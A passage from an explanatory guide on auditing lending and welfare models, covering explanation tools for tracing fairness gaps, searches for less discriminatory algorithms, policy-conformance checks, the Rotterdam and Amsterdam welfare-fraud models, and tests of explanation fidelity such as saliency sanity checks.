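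The researchers tested the tools for fidelity, consistency and usability, judging usability by whether a tool helped produce a fairer model. They also tested how well the tools explained refusals to applicants and helped manage model risk, and no tool was best at everything.

### Which tools found the inputs behind the gap

Six companies named the ten inputs they thought contributed most to the gap in each model, and some used more than one method. Including the open-source tools, there were eleven approaches. Eight combined an input's importance to the model with its association with race. Two of these subtracted one group's average SHAP values from the other's, as in the invented example.

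The other three approaches did not use importance. One chose the inputs that best predicted race. The remaining two altered one input at a time, either by leaving out applicants with unusually high or low values or by giving those applicants the average value, and recalculated the gap without retraining the model.

Nobody knew which inputs truly accounted for the gap, so the researchers compared each tool's choices with inputs picked at random. To test bankruptcies, for example, they added white applicants to the sample until bankruptcies were equally common in both groups, then measured the model's gap again. If bankruptcies accounted for much of the gap, the gap should shrink more than it would with a random input. They also ran this test on each tool's top three inputs together. The table gives the average results across models.

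| How the tool chose inputs | Approaches | Beat random choice with one input | Beat random choice with three | Rise in adverse impact ratio with one | Rise with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance and association with race | 6 | 98% | 83% | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| LIME or permutation importance, and association with race | 2 | 88% | 94% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| No measure of importance | 3 | 19% | 38% | 0.06 | 0.18 |

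An input that reveals race contributes little to the gap if the model barely uses it, which probably explains the poor results in the last row. Using an importance measure mattered much more than whether that measure was SHAP or another one. Not all SHAP-based tools did well, though, and the worst beat random choice only 25% of the time with three inputs.

This test can overstate how well the tools work. White applicants with bankruptcies are also likely to have missed payments, so making bankruptcies equally common across groups makes the groups more similar on many other inputs. A tool can therefore score well by identifying an input that is only correlated with the one the model relies on.

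A second test changed only the ten named inputs, in the direction expected to help minority applicants. In the logistic regression, this cut the standardised mean difference from 0.57 to 0.05 on average. In the gradient boosting model, the difference fell only to 0.51, and the adverse impact ratio worsened from 0.63 to 0.51 at a stricter approval threshold. Only 4% of the tools' lists for that model improved the ratio. One difficulty is that in a complex model, the same change to an input can help some applicants and hurt others.

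The tools that did well on fidelity also gave more similar results. The three best shared an average of 7.7 of their ten inputs on the simple models and 5.7 on the complex ones. The three worst shared fewer than one. All six SHAP-based tools averaged 5.5 shared inputs on the simple models but only 2.1 on the complex ones. Two lenders could therefore both use SHAP to trace a gap in the same model and report largely different lists of inputs.

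Even a single tool listed different inputs for different models. Its lists for the gradient boosting model and the larger neural network shared an average of 3.6 inputs, although both models were trained on the same data. An explanation of the gap in one model is therefore a poor guide to the gap in its replacement.

### How an automated search works

An automated search builds many models and compares their accuracy and their gaps. In joint optimisation, the training procedure tries to keep both low at once by minimising:

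prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much the gap counts. When λ is zero, the procedure optimizes only for accuracy. As the lender raises λ, the procedure trades accuracy for a smaller gap. Each value of λ produces a different model, and the lender can choose among them.

Adversarial debiasing trains the lending model alongside a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the lending model's scores. Training adjusts the lending model to predict default well while making the second model's predictions worse. When the second model does no better than chance, the scores carry little information about group.

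Another approach doesn't use group data during training. The software tries many combinations of inputs and settings, such as the depth of the trees, and keeps the accurate models. A compliance team then measures the gap between groups in each one. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* suggests using explanations to guide this search, by first removing inputs that add little to accuracy but a lot to the gap. Explanations play a smaller role here than in a drop-one analysis, because the software still has to build and test every candidate model.

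A search can also cover several types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a "horizontal" search, as opposed to a "vertical" search within one type, and uses mortgage lending as its case study. A horizontal search may be worthwhile. Among the four FinRegLab models, switching from gradient boosting to the larger neural network raised the adverse impact ratio from 0.73 to 0.81 and lowered AUC by only 0.011, before anyone had tried to reduce the gap.

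### Dropping inputs compared with automated search

Five companies proposed fairer versions of the researchers' models. Two recommended removing the inputs to which their tools attributed the gap, and one recommended giving some past borrowers more weight in training. The other two used automated searches. The researchers also added their own joint optimisation.

Removing the named inputs from the gradient boosting model worked badly. The better of the two proposals narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, and the other reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Changing the training weights had almost no effect. All three automated methods produced a range of models with smaller gaps. They raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 and reduced the AUC by about 0.025. The resulting gradient boosting models were still more accurate than the original logistic regression.

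The table shows how the fairest model from each automated method changed approvals when the lender accepted anyone with a predicted default risk below 20%. Changes are in percentage points, and the three methods appear in the same order throughout each row.

| Starting model | Approved at the start: minority / white | Change for minority applicants | Change for white applicants | Change in mistaken approvals, minority applicants |
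|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 56% / 78% | +10, +11, +20 | +2, 0, +8 | +7, +8, +16 |
| Logistic regression | 56–58% / 76–80% | +21, +10, +22 | +6, +3, +2 | +15, +7, +8 |

Mistaken approvals are loans to people who later default, and they harm borrowers as well as the lender. The searches also reduced mistaken refusals of people who would have repaid. With gradient boosting, the rate of these refusals among minority applicants fell by 6 points under one method and 9 under another. The reported fall under the third is 23 points from a starting rate of about 20%, which is impossible, so at least one figure is wrong.

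Dropping inputs did somewhat better with logistic regression, but partly because the researchers let a selection procedure replace the dropped inputs with others. One company also substantially narrowed the gap in its own model by dropping inputs, as measured by the adverse impact ratio, but there was no improvement in the standardised mean difference.

The researchers then tried the fairer models on applicants from areas with more Black and Hispanic households. The minority share of applicants rose from 20% to 28%, and the difference in default rates between the groups grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy and fairness both declined, but the models found by automated search kept their advantage over the originals.

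The results are strong evidence against expecting a fairer model after removing a few inputs that explanations link to the gap. They are weaker evidence against using explanations in other ways to search for a fairer model, because only a few companies proposed removals and the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs, so nobody could apply expert knowledge of what those inputs meant. A lender with full information might transform an input instead of dropping it, for example by replacing income with the ratio of debt to income.

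### A readable model with a large gap

An interpretable model can have a large gap between groups too. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression with no sensitive inputs had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group defined by ethnicity and social position. Differences in repayment did not explain the whole gap, because even among applicants who repaid, the model's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

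A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was only 0.58. In the FinRegLab result, by contrast, complex models had the higher ratios. Neither simplicity nor complexity reliably makes a model fairer, so a lender has to measure the gap on its own data.

The two studies also got different results from changing the training weights. Alcarva raised the ratio to 0.85 and lost only 0.011 of AUC, but the same general approach did almost nothing for Blattner and colleagues, who suspected that the company had supplied too few weights, only four. That may not be the reason, because the standard version of the method also uses four, one for each combination of group and outcome. Adversarial debiasing worked in both studies. In Alcarva's, it gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, both better than the original logistic regression's.

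### When a smaller gap means less accurate prices

A low adverse impact ratio may reflect real differences in the risk of default, so it can't show by itself that a lender has treated anyone unfairly. Coots and colleagues therefore compared profits in their audit of an online lending platform. Their results suggested that the platform overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers.

They used profits rather than default rates because default rates can differ even when a lender applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender favoured neither.

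Coots and colleagues checked two other possible explanations for the differences in profit. One was that the platform, which aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, wanted less profit from some groups, but its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest. The other was that those borrowers were better at shopping around, but a simulation in which every approved applicant accepted the first offer produced similar differences.

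The audit also shows that overall accuracy can miss differences between groups. Adding race and gender to correct the researchers' model raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A validator looking at that figure alone would have seen no reason to investigate. A lender can find the problem before it uses a new model by comparing predicted with actual default rates for each group on old loans.

The correction would have raised approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants, whose interest rates would also have risen by 0.8 points on average. A search for a higher adverse impact ratio would instead push approval rates for Black applicants up. The lender must decide whether it wants approval rates to be closer together or prices to match risk more closely, and it can't settle that by explaining the model.

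A profit test can also miss discrimination. If a lender refused some minority applicants at random and treated the rest fairly, profits would look equal across groups, because refused applicants have no repayment data.

### The dispute over group data

Joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing use each past applicant's group during training, though the finished model does not take group as an input. Lawyers disagree about whether a US lender may do this. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* says these methods are unlikely to be acceptable, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act arguably forbids using protected characteristics even to make decisions fairer. It says that searching for a fairer model without using group data in training would probably draw fewer objections.

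The argument for allowing methods that use group data in training is that the finished model gives otherwise identical applicants the same score whatever their group, and so passes the flip test. Group data also influences which model a lender uses when a compliance team measures the gap in fifty models and picks one with a small gap. The same is true of a traditional drop-one analysis. Banning all such influence would therefore rule out practices that lenders have followed for decades. Critics who object only to using group data in training need to explain why that stage should be treated differently.

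In 2023, FinRegLab reported that more lenders were adopting a compromise in which compliance teams could use automated debiasing but developers had no access to group data, to guard against misuse. Some lenders still refused to allow certain methods without clearer guidance from regulators. The revised Regulation B of 2026 may make them more cautious, since its wording on proxies covers intent to advantage a group as well as to disadvantage one.

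Leaving out group data may reduce predictive performance only slightly. When Blattner and colleagues withheld it for the new set of applicants, reaching the same level of fairness with the automated tools lowered AUC by an extra 0.01 to 0.02. But those tools replaced the missing data with predictions of each applicant's group, so the result doesn't show how well a search would work without any group information.

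### What counts as an alternative

Where disparate impact law still applies, someone has to decide whether a model from the search is a real alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that people who sue must show the alternative exists and would have a less discriminatory effect. It is less settled who should have to look for it. In 1995, the US credit union regulator wrote that a lender would have to prove that no such alternative was available. Courts have accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative costs.

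Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a less discriminatory algorithm can't be defined by numbers alone and that the legal definition must also account for what is reasonable. One reason is that anyone who already knows how past loans turned out can build a model that fits them well and has almost no gap between groups, but the model may fail on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search for a fairer model, but show that these limits are weak in a formal sense, so a firm has little excuse for not looking.

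The hardest practical question is how much accuracy a lender must give up. FinRegLab reports a suggestion that this could be decided using lenders' own validation standards. Many lenders set a range of acceptable accuracy before they approve a model, and any fairer model within that range would count as an alternative. If the invented lender's file listed any AUC of at least 0.74 as acceptable, the lender could not easily reject 10P + 2.5Z as too inaccurate. The rule might encourage lenders to set narrow ranges, and it would not help them judge a model that narrowed the gap for one protected group and widened it for another.

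## Checking that the model's behaviour fits policy

Many rules about decision models do not concern protected groups, so a model can break them without producing a gap between groups. A lender may decide that a missed payment must never raise an applicant's score. A hospital may want a cancer model to base its predictions on the tissue on a slide, not on signs of which laboratory prepared the slide. A city may forbid its welfare model from treating a lawful choice, such as sharing a flat, as a sign of fraud.

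To check for such breaches, a reviewer writes down how the model should respond to each input and compares that with how it does respond. This covers only the rules somebody thought of, so the reviewer also reads a sample of individual decisions and investigates anything odd.

### Writing down the expected direction

The reviewer goes through the inputs with someone who knows the field, such as an experienced loan officer. For each input, they note whether a higher value should raise the predicted risk, should lower it, or could reasonably do either. Koklev, who set directions for five credit datasets, relied on economic reasoning, earlier research and patterns in the training data, and set no direction where the evidence was mixed. He also checked that the order of each input's numbers matched the order of what they represent. If a database stores "no late payments" as 99, for example, the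 safest borrowers will look like the riskiest.

A quicker way is to use the data alone to decide whether each input should raise or lower the model's prediction. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) did this for a model of credit card defaults, using the correlation between each input and default. A reviewer who does this cannot discover that a pattern in the data conflicts with policy, because her expectations come from that data.

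*Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives an exact form of the rule about missed payments. If f is the predicted risk of default, xᵢ the number of missed payments and x₋ᵢ all the other inputs, then for every increase c > 0:

f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, x₋ᵢ)

To test this, the reviewer adds one missed payment to each applicant's file, changes nothing else, and counts how often the predicted risk falls. An average curve could hide these cases.

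Some rules compare two inputs. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) requires a credit score to fall further for a payment more than six months late than for one less than six months late. Suppose a model takes off 12 points for each payment 30 to 59 days late and 9 points for each payment 60 to 89 days late. Every extra late payment lowers the score, so both inputs pass when the reviewer tests them separately. But a borrower who is 55 days late would gain three points by waiting another week to pay.

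*How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) found that a model trained on a public credit dataset gave more weight to a shorter payment delay than to a longer one once an applicant had more than one late payment. The monotonicity constraints in common gradient boosting programs apply to one input at a time, so they would not have prevented this. The reviewer has to test the two inputs together, by moving a late payment from the shorter category to the longer one and checking that the predicted risk does not fall.

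### How many decisions to read

If a breach affects a share p of all decisions, the probability that n randomly chosen cases include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a breach that affects 1% of decisions, 300 cases give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Rarer breaches need much larger samples.

| Share of decisions affected | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Cases needed for a 99% chance |
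|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A reviewer who finds no breach in 300 cases can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% could still affect nearly 100 people in 10,000 decisions.

The calculation also depends on her recognising every breach she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding a breach that occurs in 1% of cases drops to 78% with 300 cases, and she needs about 600 to get back to 95%. This is a good reason to give her an explanation of each decision as well as the file and the result.

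Random sampling is a poor way to find a breach concentrated in a small group. Suppose a model mishandles 10% of applicants who recently arrived from abroad, and they make up 2% of all applicants. The breach affects 0.2% of decisions, so a random sample of 300 has only a 45% chance of including at least one mishandled case. Reading 29 randomly chosen files from that group would raise the chance to 95%.

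The reviewer should therefore add cases more likely to reveal a problem. At the invented lender, which approves scores of 90 or more, she might read files that scored between 85 and 94, since a small fault could reverse those decisions. She might also read files where the model's decision differs from that of a loan officer or a simple scorecard, or where the explanation gives most weight to an input that the expert thought unimportant. She has to keep these files separate from the random sample, because mixing them in would make breaches look more common than they are.

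### Sorting what turns up

An odd decision may have an innocent cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. The examples below are for a lender.

| Finding | How to recognise it | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | The model's input differs from the original record | The database stores "no late payments" as 99 | Correct the data, retrain and repeat the tests |
| Shortcut | The pattern disappears in data from another time or place | Applications typed in capitals score well because one careful branch typed them that way | Remove the cue, or collect data in which the coincidence does not hold |
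| Defensible surprise | Results on new cases support the pattern, and policy allows it | Predicted risk stops rising once a payment is two months late | Record the evidence and who accepted it |
| Breach | The behaviour conflicts with a written rule, however well it predicts | A longer delay costs fewer points than a shorter one | Change the model or do not use it |

The credit card model in *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* showed the levelling-off described in the third row. An expert might have expected each further month late to add risk. The reviewer can compare the curve with what happened to borrowers who were three or four months late, if there were enough of them for a reliable comparison.

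A finding can belong in more than one row. For example, a shortcut may also breach a rule about which information the model is allowed to use.

### When a cancer model recognises the hospital

A model that relies on a shortcut can get excellent test results. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 tissue slides, and 900 of A's slides and 100 of B's show cancer. A model that labels every slide from A as cancer and every slide from B as healthy is right 90% of the time, but it misses all 100 cancers at B. On a test set where half of each hospital's slides show cancer, it would be right only 50% of the time.

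Slides carry marks of their origin. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists differences in staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol. Developers of diagnostic models often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network, trained in advance on many tissue images, that converts each image into a list of numbers. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested whether ten of these networks grouped images by biology or by hospital. They introduced a "robustness index", which is above 1 when biological features outweigh hospital features. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only one network scored above 1. For nine of the ten, the researchers could predict an image's hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy.

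A diagnostic model could still ignore that information, just as a lending model might not use inputs that reveal race. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the mistakes of cancer classifiers built on these networks. They traced the errors to images of other cancer types from the same hospital, which is good evidence that the hospital affected the diagnosis.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later study of 20 networks by Kömen and colleagues. Networks trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Standardising slide colours and correcting the networks' output for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) examined individual images as well as averages. It found that the hospital outweighed biology for some images, even where biology mattered more for the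 typical image. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model because it does well on average may therefore still get diagnoses that depend on the scanner.

A reviewer can look for this shortcut by testing the model on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and on a set of slides in which hospital and diagnosis are unrelated. Both tests require her to already suspect that the model relies on the hospital.

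### Lawful choices in Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a gradient boosting model with 315 inputs to choose about 1,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model and its training data and ran a test the city could have run before deploying the model. For each input, the journalists made two copies of the data, set that input to one value for everyone in the first copy and a different value for everyone in the second, and compared the scores.

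The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. Having housemates and some lengths of relationship also raised people's scores. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists changed parenthood alone. Most of the difference therefore came from other inputs that tend to go with having children.

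Some of the findings suggested faults in the data. Many people had the language code "0", which city officials could not explain, and they were over-represented among the high scorers. Age had by far the largest effect on the score, and young people scored worst, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample as large as the training data would have included about 880.

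It is harder to decide whether housemates may count against someone. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit asked a commission of five experts and officials to judge 17 of the Rotterdam inputs. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) contains the commission's advice. The commission asked whether each input was substantively connected with entitlement to welfare, whether it was a proxy for a protected characteristic, and whether it was subjective or likely to go out of date. It accepted missed appointments, age and type of household, but rejected postcode, number of children, poor literacy and caseworkers' impressions of a person's assertiveness.

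Sharing a home is lawful, but under Dutch rules it can reduce the benefit a person is entitled to, so it is relevant to whether a payment is correct. A policy that forbids treating lawful choices as signs of fraud therefore has to specify whether they may be treated as signs of a possible mistake. El Aazani and colleagues would allow more inputs if investigations were meant to help people correct their applications than if they were meant to catch people out. They also considered gradient boosting too complex to explain to the people selected for investigation, and advised cities to investigate some people at random to monitor a model for bias.

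### Amsterdam chooses a readable model

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year Dutch people learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat, and its stated aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

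Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model would take over the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors among those it flagged. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, one employee checks the flag, another investigates and a third decides.

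The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people read each input's effect from a curve. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and postcode.

The developers also dropped some inputs after consulting the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to year of birth, among other inputs, and the developers removed it. Algorithm Audit's commission later accepted age for a similar purpose, so careful people can disagree even about an easily understood input. Despite the changes, the council still called for an end to the project in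 March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling everyone to find them was disproportionate.

### The bias tests and the correction

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw later analysed the results. Because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

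| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

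To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among people who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among people who had not deserved it, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

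The correction also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table and increased the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

### What the pilot showed

The city then tested Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications between spring and late summer 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would uncover a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

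The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to it, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left the city without a direct comparison.

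The city had some reason to call the bias results inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The real numbers may have been more or less decisive, but 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates across several groups.

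Being able to read the model helped people decide which inputs it should have. The council could object to year of birth because the developers had explained what the model used. Anyone could also see that the number of addresses on file affected the score, and ask whether moving house should count against an applicant. But there was no curve for nationality. The city discovered the original bias only by comparing errors across groups, which it could have done just as well with an unreadable model.

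The excess investigations were more predictable. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases is likely to overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants. A reviewer could have spotted this danger before the pilot by comparing the two percentages. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

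Neither the curves nor the earlier tests had given any sign that the bias would reverse, and Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why it did. Only running the model on new applicants could have revealed the reversal.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

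Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. He saw the project as an experiment that could lead to fairer screening. De Zwart thought adjusting the model would not help, because the city should not use people's past behaviour to predict whether they would break the rules. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had distrusted the model from the start and would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the burden of paperwork.

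The pilot strengthened both critics' cases by casting doubt on the benefit that was supposed to justify the risk. But cancelling Smart Check did not remove bias from the system, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

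## Testing the explanations and their readers

A compliance check can go wrong because an explanation is false or because the reviewer misreads it. Suppose the lender in our example replaces its score with a gradient boosting model, and a SHAP chart gives almost no weight to years at the address. Before the compliance lawyer relies on that chart, a validator should test whether it describes the model accurately and whether the lawyer is likely to understand it.

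### Repeating the explanation

The easiest test is to run the tool on the same applicant several times, each time with a new random seed (the number that starts the sampling), because LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples. The explanation fails if the main reasons change order, or if an input counts for the applicant in one run and against her in another. Larger samples usually fix this. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed. For a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, they settled on 3,000 samples per explanation for both methods.

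The background data need the same test, because many SHAP tools use a small sample of applicants as the baseline. Under the invented lender's original score, 10P + 5Z, an applicant with a payment record (P) of 7 gets +2.5 for it when the baseline is all 2,000 applicants. If the standard deviation of payment records is 2 and the tool draws 100 applicants as its background, the value will be negative about one time in ten. With 25 applicants, it will be negative about one time in four.

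A validator can also retrain the model itself with a new seed. If the explanation changes, both explanations may be correct, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The lender then has to check the exact model it plans to use.

### Comparing methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered two methods to disagree if they named different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers because the methods use different units.

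Explanation methods can disagree even about a formula that anyone can read. The table gives explanations of the original score of 70 for an applicant with a payment record of 3 and eight years at the address (Z).

| Method | What it computes | Payment record | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points gained for each unit of increase | +10 | +5 |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the applicant's value | +30 | +40 |
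| Interventional SHAP | Points gained or lost compared with the average applicant | −37.5 | +17.5 |

Gradient × input ranks the address first, while the other two rank the payment record first. Only SHAP gives the payment record a negative value. All three results are correct because the methods compute different quantities. A validator should write down what each method computes before treating a disagreement as a fault. If two methods are meant to compute the same quantity and still disagree, at least one is unreliable for this model.

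A common measure of agreement is the share of inputs that appear in both methods' lists of the top k:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both lists / k

Krishna and colleagues used this and five other measures to compare six methods on four datasets. For one dataset, about criminal defendants, they compared the top five of only seven inputs. Any two such lists share at least three inputs, and random lists share 3.6 on average, so an agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance. Measures that also required the same rank or direction showed more disagreement.

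The methods disagreed more about the German loan data than about the defendants, and most of all about text. When they explained how a model sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Grouping pixels into regions may have helped, as grouping related inputs did in FinRegLab's credit models, but the two pairs also used different methods.

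### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of one model's predictions about defendants. About half worked in industry and the rest were academics. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, the researchers asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition.

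The study's best-known finding is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements or no rule at all. That percentage comes from the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five did not know what to do, and two tried to measure fidelity. This is a reasonable warning but a poor estimate of how common the problem is. Measuring fidelity may not settle the disagreements either. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* points out that the proposed metrics reflect different ideas of what an explanation should do and can give conflicting results.

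Choosing an explanation method by intuition is especially risky in a compliance check, because the reviewer is looking for behaviour that nobody expected. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. A reviewer who preferred the more familiar method could have dismissed that clue instead of following it up with a flip test on race.

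*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could help if the training produces a simpler model that is easier to explain. But agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model when the developer has trained for it, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Changing the inputs an explanation names

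If an explanation ranks income first, changing income should usually move the output more than changing a low-ranked input. To test this, the validator replaces the values of the top inputs with those from other applicants and records how far the output moves. She then does the same with randomly chosen inputs. The explanation fails if its top inputs move the output no more than the random ones do. She should also change some inputs in pairs, since single changes can miss joint effects.

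Another version removes the named inputs and retrains the model, which requires access to the training data. It measures how well a new model performs without those inputs, rather than whether the original model relied on them. Accuracy may fall only slightly because the data contained a substitute, as with the invented lender's switch to years in the current job. An explanation that the original score relied on the address could still be correct.

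### Randomising the model

An explanation that stays the same when the model changes cannot be describing the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so a faithful map of it should have looked quite different from a map of the network trained on the correct labels.

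Simple gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces an output back to the pixels, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original values had dropped to about zero.

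A lender can run the second test by shuffling the repayment outcomes among past borrowers and training a copy of its model on the shuffled data. The tool fails if it explains the copy's decisions in much the same way as the real model's. But passing doesn't show that the tool's explanations are correct. For example, a tool that reversed the direction of every input's effect would pass, because its explanations would still change with the model.

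Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on images designed for the purpose. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that several methods, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responded to randomisation. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image model, found that the maps changed a lot, and concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. But the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the model's weights.

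### Planting a known flaw

A more demanding test is to build a model with a known flaw and see whether the tool reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In the hand X-rays, they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to treat the tag as a sign of age.

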